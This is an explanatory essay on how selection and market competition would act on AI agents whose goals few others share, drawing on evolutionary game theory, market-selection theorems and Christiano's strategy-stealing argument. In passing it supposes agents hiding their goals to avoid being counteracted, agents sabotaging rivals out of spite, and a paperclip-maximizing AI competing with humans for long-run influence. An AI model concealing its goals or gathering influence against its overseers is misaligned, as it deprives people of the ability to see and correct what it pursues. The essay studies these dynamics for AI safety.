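# Selection pressures on AI agents with unusual goals in multi-agent environments

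## What counts as an unusual goal, and how selection acts on it

An AI agent has an unusual goal if few of the other agents in its environment share it. That environment might be a market, a message board or a pool of computing power. A selection pressure on such agents is a systematic difference in growth that makes them more or less common over time. Most of the theory comes from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price started in the 1970s by treating an animal's payoff in a game as its reproductive success (Traulsen and Hauert, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, 2008). Selection matters to AI safety because people may hope that an unusual goal will die out or that it will last.

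*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates an economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each farm is run by an AI agent that follows a short written list of principles, its constitution. A barley farm and a hops farm have to trade to make beer, and each agent then decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Every round, 40 farms close and 40 new ones open. A farm's chance of winning a new one is proportional to what it invested, and the new farm inherits the winner's constitution.

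Suppose that 99 of the constitutions call for investing everything and one calls for sending half to humans, that every farm has the same harvest, and that every trade goes through. Among the 50 farms that grow the same crop as the farm with the unusual constitution, the 49 ordinary farms invest one unit each and the unusual one invests half a unit. On average, the unusual farm therefore gets about 0.2 of the 20 new farms for that crop, and each ordinary farm gets about 0.4. Every farm has a 0.6 probability of surviving the round, so by the end of it an ordinary farm has become 1.004 farms on average, and the unusual one 0.8.

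### Rare, costly, harmful

The odd farm's goal is rare, and it leaves its holder with fewer resources. It doesn't harm the other farms, which get slightly more of the new farms than they otherwise would. Words like "deviant" and "misaligned" tend to combine rarity, disadvantage to the holder and harm to others, but these are worth separating because each can occur without the others.

Whether a goal is unusual depends on the population. In Chassang's simulations, all 100 farms start out sending half to humans, so the unusual agent is the one that keeps everything. By the same arithmetic, a lone hoarder would gain about 0.78 new farms on average and become roughly 1.4 farms in a single round. Here the unusual goal helps its holder multiply, so a goal's rarity alone doesn't determine whether it will spread.

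The cost of a goal is the resources an agent spends on it that would otherwise have helped the agent's type grow. Some unusual goals have no cost. For example, an agent that prefers red seeds to blue ones of equal yield grows at the ordinary rate. An agent can also succeed at a costly goal while its type declines. The sharing farm may follow its constitution exactly in every round and still belong to a shrinking type.

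The hoarder harms humans by depriving them of beer. It also wins new farms that sharers would have won, but it does nothing directly to any other farm. An agent that spoiled its rivals' beer would harm them directly, and it would benefit if the spoiling took few resources, because new farms go to whoever invests most relative to the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) warns specifically that when developers select systems on performance relative to other agents, one agent gains from another's loss, and aggression or spite can be advantageous.

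### Outcompeted or counteracted

An agent like the sharing farm is outcompeted because it has less left over to grow with. Nobody objects to what it does, and its partners trade with it on the usual terms.

If the other agents can read a partner's constitution before they trade, as in Chassang's game, they can refuse to trade with any farm that gives beer to humans. When they do, the odd farm makes no beer and wins no new farms, and after one round it is down to 0.6 of a farm on average. This agent is counteracted, meaning that others act against it because of its goal.

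Being outcompeted and being counteracted both lower an agent's growth rate, but they depend on different things. How badly an agent is outcompeted depends on how many resources its goal uses, and a goal that uses none causes no such loss. Counteraction can ruin even an agent with that kind of goal, provided that others can tell what the goal is. The opponents usually lose something too, since a hops farm that refuses to trade with the odd barley farm makes no beer that round either. The damage also depends on how many opponents join in. If one potential partner in fifty refuses, the odd farm loses 2% of its trades, and if all fifty refuse, it loses all of them. An agent might escape counteraction by hiding its goal, but hiding the goal doesn't reduce the resources it uses.

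Opposition can block an agent's goal without slowing its growth. If someone intercepts the beer on its way to humans, the goal fails but the farm expands as before. So whether a *type* of agent dies out is a question about copies and resources, separate from whether the agents achieve their goal.

### What copying means for an AI agent

In the farming game, inheritance is a rule of the simulation. Outside it, an AI agent's goal can pass to new agents in several ways. A company can start another thousand instances of the same model with the same instructions, which passes the goal on unchanged. A developer can fine-tune a model by training it further on new data, and the successor keeps some of its predecessor's dispositions and loses others. A user can fork the instructions by copying the text file that tells an agent what to pursue, changing a few lines and running it on a different model.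 An agent with an income could, if its operators allowed it, buy computing power and run more copies of itself, which is the closest match to a farm winning new farms in the game.

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which are copied, from interactors, which meet their environment as wholes and so cause some replicators to be copied more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces the term "interactor" to Hull's work of 1980. For AI, the weights and instruction files are replicators and the running agents are interactors. An agent that stops when its task is done has lost nothing in the evolutionary sense, because selection depends on whether anyone runs its weights and instructions again.

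Copying alone does not produce evolution. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions:

1. Individuals differ.
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Fitness is heritable, in the sense that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

The conditions do not require a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin notes that cultural inheritance would be enough. How far AI systems meet the conditions in practice is an empirical question.

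Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, finds the third condition badly worded, because it is the trait that has to be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation is taller, even if height no longer brings any advantage. Something similar seems quite likely to happen with AI, since a disposition that helped one model sell can carry over into a successor whose customers do not care about it. Godfrey-Smith also sees no need for variation to be random, and he does not treat artificial selection as a separate kind of process. His account therefore still covers a developer who designs variants and keeps the best sellers. Shutting agents down without copying any is a doubtful case. It changes the mix of agents, but he largely agrees that culling alone is only part of natural selection.

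Inheritance is probably the condition that AI meets least reliably. Biological offspring differ from their parents by small random changes, but *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) points out that an AI designing its own successor might produce something that has little in common with it after a single generation.

### Selection without competition, and competition without selection

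Lewontin adds that selection doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Suppose two types of agent start in equal numbers, with computing power to spare, and one doubles every month while the other doubles every two months. After a year the fast type has multiplied 4,096-fold and the slow type 64-fold, so the slow type's share has fallen from 50% to 1.5% even though its numbers have grown. Whether that counts as disappearing depends on whether one cares about shares or numbers. Shares mostly matter for influence over a market, but numbers may matter more for the risk that some agent somewhere does a particular harmful thing.

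Competition can also occur without selection. Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve "by influencing adaptation to the environment's demands", and they separate these from competitive pressures, which can exist where adaptation is impossible. For example, two trading programs that undercut each other all day are competing, but there is no selection if their owners never retrain, replace or copy either one.

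Their broad definition of selection pressure includes gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights step by step during training, as well as developers' and users' choices about which systems to keep. They compare gradient descent to the growth of a single organism, and those choices to evolution proper. A narrower definition is more useful for questions about populations. In this sense, a selection pressure is a systematic difference in fitness between types that changes their shares of the population, and fitness is the rate at which a type gains copies, compute, money or users compared with other types.

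### Growth and decline in a large population

The standard description of changing shares is the replicator equation. Write x for a type's share of the population, f for its fitness and f̄ for the average fitness of everyone. Then

dx/dt = x (f − f̄)

A type becomes more common when its fitness is above average and less common when it is below, at a speed that depends on the size of the gap. Traulsen and Hauert note that the equation covers both reproduction in proportion to fitness and imitation, where individuals copy better performers with a probability proportional to the expected gain. It therefore describes users copying one another's successful instruction files about as well as it describes bacteria reproducing.

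If sharing farms have a fitness of 0.5 and make up 1% of a large population of hoarders, the average fitness is 0.995. Their share of the population then falls to about 0.1% in 4.6 units of time. In Chassang's version, which divides the right-hand side of the equation by the average fitness, one unit is the average lifetime of a farm. The two versions nearly agree here because the average fitness is so close to 1. If the goal reduced growth by 1% instead of by half, the same fall would take about 230 lifetimes.

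That calculation holds fitness fixed, but fitness often depends on which other agents are present. In that case, four payoffs determine how selection acts. Let A be the unusual type and B the common one. An A agent earns *a* when it meets another A and *b* when it meets a B. A B agent earns *c* when it meets an A and *d* when it meets another B.

| Payoffs | What becomes of the unusual type A |
|---|---|
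| a < c and b < d | It disappears, whatever its starting share |
| a > c and b > d | It takes over, whatever its starting share |
| a > c and b < d | It takes over above a threshold share and disappears below it |
| a < c and b > d | It settles at a stable share alongside B |
| a = c and b = d | Selection leaves its share alone |

The expression (d − b)/(a − b − c + d) gives both the threshold and the stable share. If two equally productive types refuse to deal with each other, so that a and d are 1 and b and c are 0, the threshold is one half. Newcomers at 1% of the population lose 99% of their trades and die out, even though their goal doesn't make them less productive. The Hawk–Dove game is the classic example of a stable mixture. Hawks fight for a prize and Doves retreat. If the loss from an injury is ten times the value of the prize, Hawks settle at a stable 10% of the population.

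A population is evolutionarily stable if it drives out any small group of newcomers of another type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes Maynard Smith's test for this. Rare newcomers meet almost nobody but incumbents, so their share shrinks if they earn less in those meetings than incumbents earn from one another. If they earn exactly the same, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with newcomers, and incumbents must earn more from a newcomer than newcomers earn from each other. For example, if incumbents earn 1 from everybody, and newcomers earn 1 from incumbents and 2 from one another, a lone newcomer has no advantage. Once there are two newcomers and they meet, their type outgrows the incumbents.

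Equivalently, a population is stable if it has an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which every newcomer type shrinks. Newcomers above the barrier may not shrink, and the barrier can be low. Chassang proves that a population of pure hoarders is evolutionarily stable in the farming game, so sharers who arrive late will dwindle if their share is below the barrier.

### Chance in a small population

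In the replicator equation, a new type with exactly average fitness keeps its starting share forever. Real populations are finite, and in a population of 100, chance alone can eliminate a type or make it dominant. The usual model for this is the Moran process. At each step, one randomly drawn agent copies itself and one randomly drawn agent disappears, so the population stays at size N. Fitter agents are more likely to be drawn for copying, but fitness doesn't affect which agent disappears. Since no new types enter, one type eventually takes over the whole population. A new type's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over after starting with a single agent.

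Let r be the newcomer's fitness when everyone else's is 1. Whatever number of newcomers there are at some moment, the chance of losing one at the next step, divided by the chance of gaining one, comes to 1/r. From ratios of this kind Traulsen and Hauert derive the fixation probability, which for constant r is 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/rᴺ⁻¹. The sum is a geometric series, so the result simplifies to

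(1 − 1/r) / (1 − r⁻ᴺ)

When r is 1, every term of the series is 1 and the answer is 1/N. The formula gives these values:

| Newcomer's fitness | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1% higher | 10.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Equal | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% lower | 9.6% | 0.6% | 4 in 10 million |
| 10% lower | 5.9% | 3 in a million | practically zero |

Among 100 agents, a newcomer with a 1% handicap does only moderately worse than one with no handicap. One takeover would take about 170 such arrivals on average, compared with 100 arrivals with no handicap. With a 10% handicap, it would take about 340,000. As a rough rule, a handicap matters more than luck once the handicap multiplied by the number of agents is well above 1. A 1% handicap therefore hardly matters among ten agents but almost rules out a takeover among a thousand.

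In the top row, a fitter newcomer's chance of taking over approaches a limit as N grows. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) gives this limit as 1 − 1/r, which is about 9% for a 10% advantage. A type that is better at growing therefore still vanishes about ten times in eleven, generally while it is only a handful of agents. Seeing one unusual agent come and go is thus very weak evidence of selection against its goal. Stronger evidence would have to come from many introductions and a takeover rate that differs from 1/N.

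A constant r is a reasonable assumption for an agent that is merely outcompeted, but not for one that is counteracted, because its fitness is lowest when it is the only one of its type. For two equally productive types that refuse to trade with each other, Chassang's formulas give a single newcomer among 100 agents a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of taking over, or less than 2 in 10³⁰. A goal that doesn't slow its holder's growth but that others oppose can therefore be far less likely to take over than an unopposed goal that reduces its holder's growth by a tenth.

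But many newcomers can also arrive at once. Hammond and colleagues stress how easily software duplicates, and an operator could replace fifty of the hundred agents overnight. Starting at half the population raises an outcompeted type's chance of takeover to only 0.5% if its handicap is 10%, and to 38% if its handicap is 1%. From the same start, the type that everyone else refused to trade with has a 50% chance.

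## What it costs an agent to spend resources on its own goal

Take two lineages of agents, where a lineage is an agent together with all the copies that descend from it. Both start with the same resources, and both can double whatever they invest each period. One reinvests everything. The other first spends a share s of its resources on its goal and reinvests the rest, so it grows by a factor of 2(1 − s) per period instead of 2. After t periods, its size relative to the pure reinvestor is

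(1 − s)ᵗ

The factor of 2 cancels out, and so would any other rate of return, as long as both lineages earn it.

If s is 10%, the spender's share of their combined resources falls from 50% to about 9% in 22 periods. If s is 1%, the same fall takes about 230 periods. The loss compounds however small s is, but it takes roughly 1/s periods to become serious.

A goal that takes 10% of an agent's income slows its growth less than one that takes 10% of everything the agent owns. If resources grow continuously and an agent spends a tenth of its income on its goal, its growth rate is a tenth lower. Its resources double nine times while those of an agent that reinvests everything double ten times, so it ends up with half as much. If it instead spent a tenth of its whole stock in each of ten periods, it would end up with 35% as much. Chassang's lone sharing farm likewise loses fairly little, because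 it gives away part of its harvest rather than part of the farm itself.

### How many doublings are left

Growth on finite resources must eventually stop, and the number of doublings before then limits how far a spender can fall behind. The table gives the spender's share of the combined resources when the two lineages start equal.

| Share of resources spent each period | After 10 doublings | After 30 doublings | After 100 doublings |
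|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.5% | 42.5% | 26.8% |
| 5% | 37.5% | 17.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 25.9% | 4.1% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 0.1% | one in a billion | practically zero |

Thirty doublings multiply resources by about a billion, so two lineages that together hold a billionth of everything they could ever reach have about thirty doublings left. Over that period, a lineage that spends 1% of its resources on its own goal falls only slightly behind the other, while one that spends half has no hope of keeping up. An agent that put off all such spending until growth ended would avoid even the small loss.

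This limit holds only if shares stop changing when growth stops. They may keep changing, because agents can still sell claims on their future income. In the standard economic models of this process, total output never grows, but the less thrifty traders still end up with almost nothing because they sell their future income to traders who are willing to wait for it.

### The market selection hypothesis

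Economists first used this kind of argument to defend the convenient assumption that firms maximize profits, which critics questioned because real managers don't calculate the way textbook firms do. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that it doesn't matter how managers decide. A business whose behavior happens to be consistent with maximizing returns will prosper and expand, and any other business will lose resources unless someone outside keeps supplying more. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, recall that they coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the idea that markets shift resources toward rational decision-makers.

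In 1950, Armen Alchian had made the weaker claim that firms survive by doing better than their actual competitors, even if they could do better still, as Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection*. In a race, the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf". The difference between the two claims matters a lot for an agent with a goal that uses up resources. An agent that spends 10% of its resources on an unusual goal loses to a rival that reinvests perfectly, but it beats rivals that waste 15%.

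The stronger version has problems even for firms. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which owners choose how much of a firm's earnings to withdraw as dividends. The firm exists to pay its owners, but paying them leaves it with less money to cover losses. Owners who maximize the expected value of their dividends never leave more than a certain amount in the firm, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving forever.

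### Patience and accurate beliefs

For investors, economists have proved a version of the hypothesis. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved it for an economy whose output comes from a fixed set of assets. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended it to every allocation in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The economy has a finite number of traders who live forever, and the result needs several conditions:

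- Markets are complete, which means that traders can buy a claim on every possible state of the world at every date.
- Total output stays between two fixed positive limits.
- Each trader maximizes expected utility, added up over time and discounted at a constant rate.
- Extra consumption is always worth something, but less and less as consumption rises, and its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.
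- No trader is certain that something possible won't happen.

Under these conditions, a trader's survival depends on its patience and the accuracy of its beliefs, but not on its attitude to risk. A trader that doesn't survive "vanishes", meaning that its consumption tends to zero.

When the state of the world is an independent draw each period, like a coin flip, one number sums up a trader's prospects:

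survival index = ln β − Σ p ln(p/q)

Here β is the trader's discount factor. A β of 0.96 means that satisfaction next period counts for 96% as much as the same amount now. The sum, called relative entropy, runs over the possible states, where p is the true probability of a state and q is the probability the trader assigns to it. It is zero if the trader's beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Blume and Easley prove that any trader whose index is below the highest in the economy vanishes with probability 1.

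The proof compares two traders. In an efficient allocation, traders consume more in the periods they care about more and in the histories they consider more likely. As a result, the impatient or mistaken trader's marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, grows exponentially relative to the other trader's, at a rate equal to the difference between their survival indices. The other trader's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because nobody can consume more than total output. The impatient or mistaken trader's marginal utility must therefore rise without limit, and whatever the exact shape of the utility function, that happens only if its consumption tends to zero.

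Suppose that one trader has a discount factor of 0.96, and another has correct beliefs but a discount factor of 0.95. The logarithms of these factors are −0.0408 and −0.0513, so the more patient trader wins unless its belief error exceeds about 0.0105 per period. That leaves a fair amount of room for error. If the only uncertainty is a fair coin and the more patient trader believes the chance of heads is 57%, its error is 0.0099 and it still wins. At 58%, the error is 0.0130 and it loses.

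The growth-cost formula applies directly to traders with logarithmic utility, who spend a share 1 − β of their wealth each period and invest the rest. The two traders therefore spend 4% and 5%. If they start with equal wealth and both have correct beliefs, the less patient trader's wealth after t periods is (0.95/0.96)ᵗ times the other's. Its share of their combined wealth takes about 220 periods to fall from 50% to 9%, so the long-run result takes centuries to emerge if a period is a year.

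Attitude to risk can drop out because the condition on utility excludes the most reckless gamblers, who would go broke. For example, an agent that wants as many units of something as possible, and values the millionth as much as the first, doesn't satisfy the condition. If this agent is repeatedly offered an even-money bet that it wins 60% of the time, it stakes everything each time, because that raises its expected wealth by 20% per round. After ten rounds, it has a 0.6% chance of having anything left. An agent following the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth, would stake a fifth of its wealth each time, and its wealth would grow by about 2% per round in the long run.

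Having many copies only postpones the ruin. If a thousand copies start with one unit each and always stake everything on separate bets, then after ten rounds they have about 6,200 units in total on average, held by about six winners. After thirty rounds, the chance that any copy has anything left is about 1 in 4,500. Blume and Easley raise this kind of objection to a 1991 argument by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann, who claimed that overconfident traders could thrive as a group while the typical member's share dwindled. The claim depends on letting the number of traders go to infinity before time does. But AI agents may be able to avoid ruin in a way that separate human traders can't. If the thousand copies pooled their winnings after every round and divided them equally, the pool would grow by close to 20% in almost every round.

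### What this means for odd tastes

The survival index accounts for how much a trader saves, but not for what it spends the rest on. If two agents predict equally well, one that spends 5% of its wealth per period on digging canals that nobody wants has the same prospects as one that spends 5% on yachts. An unusual goal is therefore a handicap only if its holder spends more than its rivals spend on their own purposes, and human owners and ordinary firms also take money out.

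The hardest rival to compete with is an agent that never spends anything on a goal. The theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because its traders all have discount factors below 1 and consume something. But Blume and Easley also describe their earlier work, which models traders as rules for saving and investing, without preferences. In that model, a trader that saves at the highest rate and divides its investments according to the true probabilities eventually holds all the wealth, if no other trader does both. A single agent that reinvests everything and predicts well would therefore be enough to take all the wealth from the agents that spend. Without one, the thriftiest spender wins. This model is probably closer to AI agents that follow written instructions, since an instruction to reinvest everything is easy to write.

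An agent's goal can affect how much it saves. An agent that wants to cure a disease within ten years has a reason to spend early, so it acts like a trader with a low discount factor. An agent that wants to build something in a million years can save nearly everything until then. This kind of selection favors the second agent, even if its goal is much stranger.

A preference can also distort what an agent invests in. Kogan, Ross and colleagues point out in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (2004) that a trader with wrong beliefs behaves exactly like one with correct beliefs who cares more about some outcomes than others. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility might have a goal that is easier to advance the more often a fair coin lands heads. If each heads makes all its later resources count for a third more than they would have after tails, the agent will bet as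 if heads had a probability of 4/7. This lowers the expected log growth of its resources by 0.0103 per flip, nearly as much as having a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.96. The loss threatens the agent's survival only because the effect of each heads accumulates. If heads only raised the value of what the agent consumed that day, the effect on its marginal utility would stay within fixed limits, and its long-run survival wouldn't be at risk.

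Two traders who are equally patient and have identical beliefs get the same index, and neither drives the other out. In the logarithmic case, their relative wealth never changes, so a rare goal stays equally rare. Traders can also have equal indices but be wrong in different ways. Blume and Easley show that in the simplest such cases, with equal discount factors, each trader's share of the wealth repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 100%, as random events match first one set of beliefs and then another.

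### Where the theorem fails

Real markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can buy claims on only a few of the things that might happen. Blume and Easley show that the hypothesis can fail in such markets, and that utility functions can then matter for survival. In an example from their 2008 survey, two equally patient traders buy the same asset from a third. The asset doubles their money each period. The realist knows this, but the optimist believes the asset triples their money. With the utility function in the example, the optimist saves three eighths of its wealth each period and the realist saves a quarter. Both earn the same actual return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the realist's grows by half every period. The realist has half of their joint wealth at date 1, a sixth at date 5 and 2.5% at date 10. It can't profit from the optimist's mistake because nobody sells a claim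 that would let it bet against the tripling.

This makes the theorem a weak guide for AI agents that can save but have little access to insurance or side bets. It also gives unusual goals another way to prosper. An agent that is irrationally hopeful about a project may save more than it would with accurate beliefs, and if others have no way to bet against it, the extra saving helps its type grow.

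Growth changes the result too, even with complete markets. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, finds that survival in a growing economy depends on relative risk aversion as well as on patience and beliefs. This number, γ, measures how quickly extra resources lose their value. If γ is 1, an agent that becomes twice as rich values another unit half as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much. For an economy that grows at a steady rate g, the formula in Blume and Easley's survey amounts to adding (1 − γ)g to the survival index. (Yan defines the index with the opposite sign, so that the lowest one survives.)

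At 2% growth, a trader with a γ of 2 loses 0.02 from its index compared with one whose γ is 1. That is about twice the gap between discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95, so the less patient trader now wins if it has the lower γ. In an economy that doubles every period, the loss is 0.69, about 66 times that gap. Blume and Easley warn against attributing this to risk, because the same calculation applies when the future is certain. An agent would rather spend now than later if it expects to be much richer soon and extra resources quickly lose their value to it. Fast growth therefore favors goals for which more resources are almost always better over goals that modest resources can nearly satisfy, whatever the content of those goals.

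In the standard theory, γ measures both how much an agent dislikes risk and how unwilling it is to move consumption from one period to another. *Recursive preferences* separate the two, so an agent can be very cautious about gambles and still be quite willing to wait. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) studies an economy with two types of agent that have such preferences and differ in their beliefs. When dislike of risk is stronger than unwillingness to shift consumption over time, the type with the less accurate beliefs dominates, or the two types coexist, for broad ranges of plausible parameter values. Borovička traces this to how risk sharing, speculation and saving decisions affect one another. Nobody knows whether an AI agent's choices fit the standard preferences or the recursive ones. Until somebody measures them,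 the claim that markets eliminate agents with poor beliefs rests partly on an assumption about psychology that economists made for convenience.

The remaining exception is that traders can lose nearly all their wealth and still influence prices. Friedman's argument assumed that the influence disappears with the money, but the published version of Kogan and colleagues' paper (2006) shows that it can persist. In their simplest example, given in full in the 2004 draft, a stock will pay a dividend somewhere between 0 and 1, with high dividends more likely than low ones. If everybody has logarithmic utility, the stock costs half as much as a bond that is certain to pay 1. Then a trader with very little wealth arrives and buys claims to nearly all of the output if the dividend is tiny. Everybody else would be desperate for goods in that event, so they value those claims extremely highly. The stock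 price drops to about a quarter of the bond price and stays there even as the newcomer's wealth approaches zero.

In their dynamic model with logarithmic utility, a trader who is permanently too pessimistic always ends up with a negligible share of the wealth. Yet if the economy runs for long enough, there is a time when this trader very probably has almost no wealth left and the stock price is still far below what it would be without the trader. So an AI agent whose goal led it to pay heavily for protection against one rare disaster could shift the price of that protection for everyone, long after its share of total resources had become negligible.

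## Whether an agent can copy the winning strategy and pursue its goal later

An agent can gather resources exactly as its most successful rivals do if it puts off its own goal until growth ends. If every agent with a long-term goal can do that, competition hardly favors one goal over another.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and that an AI with an alien goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips, controls the other 1%. He asks whether humans can expect to decide what happens to 99% of the universe, and answers using an argument by Jessica Taylor. If humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at acquiring influence, there are 100 competitors in the same position. By symmetry, each should expect 1% of the final influence,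 so humans should expect 99% in total.

The symmetry holds only if the groups can do whatever the AI can do. Christiano therefore assumes that for any strategy the AI might use, "there is an analogous strategy that a similarly-sized group of humans can use" to capture a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later how to use it, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. The clearest example is money, since an AI that works for humans can make every investment that the paperclip AI makes and give the profits to the humans. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain two-player games. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so both would win, which is impossible.

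Taylor's argument also works for a single agent with an unusual goal. If one agent in a hundred wants something odd and copies the others' methods, it should expect to keep its 1% share. But it is in a weaker position than the majority, because some strategies consist of working with agents that share one's goal. Christiano points out that a majority can copy such a strategy from a minority, but not the other way around. A majority can also stop what a minority is doing instead of copying it. Christiano's argument is therefore more reassuring about common goals than about rare ones.

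Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail but still considers it a good enough approximation to reason from.

### Colonists who wait

Carl Shulman had already applied the idea to the settlement of the universe in a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*. He imagines two neighboring civilizations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians are almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies and only then turn resources into happy lives.

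Both civilizations send out self-replicating probes, which land at a star, build more probes and send them on. A probe needs an AI, astronomical records and a vast store of technical knowledge. The Eudaimonians' instructions for what to do after the race might add a billionth to that data. Since the data is a small part of the probe's mass, the instructions might slow the probe by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts have traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which is negligible compared with random differences in the distances between stars.

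Even a trillionth would be too much in an endless race, but this one ends after some billions of light-years because the expansion of the universe carries more distant galaxies out of reach.

The size of the penalty still matters a lot. Suppose the civilizations start 10 light-years apart, probes fly in straight lines, and whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Ignoring the expansion of space, the stars that the slower side reaches first lie in a ball whose width is roughly 10 light-years divided by the speed penalty. The table gives the ball's share of the volume within 10 billion light-years.

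| Speed penalty | Width of the ball in light-years | Slower side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 10 trillion | 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 100 billion | 46% |
| 1 in a billion | 10 billion | 12.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | practically zero |

The penalty Shulman estimates is small enough that the Eudaimonians would lose little of their share, but they would lose three quarters of it if the penalty were a thousand times larger. These figures assume that the faster probes can fly past stars the slower Eudaimonians already hold. If the faster probes have to stop for fuel and can't use those stars, they must go around, and the Eudaimonians keep more.

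### Burning the commons

The Locusts might gain far more than a trillionth by giving up resources for speed. Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a wave of colonization in which nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled star systems, colonists' values vary, and expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine what happens at the frontier.

In his model, a colony grows for a while and then launches N seeds, of which one in A survives the trip, so it founds N/A new colonies on average. If N/A were above 1 at the frontier, some colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little farther, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of everybody else. Their descendants would then be the frontier. The process stops only when N/A is exactly 1. At that point, even a colony that launches a million seeds has one successor on average, because colonists have given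 up all their potential growth for speed.

Selection at the frontier therefore favors colonists who value whatever keeps them there. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves charcoal and ash. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they rush to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations.

Shulman accepts that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as the extra speed increased the total amount they could eventually turn into happy lives. But the reason to do so weakens as the unclaimed space runs out, and there is no reason to burn the last systems. His case is stronger because volume grows with the cube of distance. If the Eudaimonians matched the Locusts until their probes had covered half the distance to the limit, the burning would have used up at most an eighth of the volume. A 1% speed advantage over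 the second half would then win the Locusts only a strip along the border.

A commenter on the post, apparently Hanson, agreed that colonists can keep a large share of the resources if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a system only once it is too far behind the frontier to matter. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

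Hanson's result also depends on there being many generations of colonists. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his short hops with long-range settlement, which has few generations and uses limited resources, so selection has less opportunity to act. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If that's right, the founders may need only one launch to reach even the farthest of those galaxies, with no generations of colonists in between.

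Hanson mentions that even in his model, slower waves could follow the first and live on resources it leaves behind because they grow too slowly. A wave moving at 90% of the first wave's speed would reach 73% of its volume. An unusual goal that slow-growing resources can serve might therefore persist even if agents with that goal are never in the first wave, although Hanson doesn't work out this case.

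### Goals that can't wait

Some goals lose most of their value if postponed. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those that devote resources to things like humor, love, art and play. He worries that agents without such interests will outcompete them. In one of his scenarios, the survivors do nothing but work. In another, minds that exist as software delegate more and more of their functions to specialized modules, until there may be no conscious being left. Art and play may have lasted partly because they are hard-to-fake signals of ability, and future agents may have ways to prove their ability that take fewer resources. Bostrom concludes that under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of agent do well.

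Shulman's colonists avoid this problem because they want the future to contain happy people and don't mind if hardly any exist during the race. An agent can't postpone its goal in this way if it wants to enjoy itself throughout or keep particular people alive.

In Christiano's example, humans hold 99% of the wealth and an AI holds 1%. If the humans put only a tenth of their share into influencing the future and spend the rest, while the AI puts in all of its share, the AI ends up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. That is right if the humans set aside the tenth and leave it untouched, because it then grows as fast as the AI's wealth. If they keep drawing on it, the growth-cost formula applies and they fall further behind. Wei Dai objected in the comments that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value, if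 people would on reflection have wanted to care more about the long term. Christiano also suggests that a majority could take back the advantage, for example by taxing savers.

For AI agents in today's markets, the bigger obstacle is probably that they can't count on being around later. If an agent's operators replace it next year, it will have gained nothing by waiting unless its successor has the same goal and gets the resources.

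### Means that an agent won't use

An agent that refuses to lie, steal or threaten can't copy a strategy that depends on doing so. Joe Carlsmith, in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), includes such rules among the exceptions to strategy-stealing. He also includes cases where the winning strategy itself creates what the agent wants to prevent. For example, an agent that wants less suffering gains little from a strategy that requires a lot of it.

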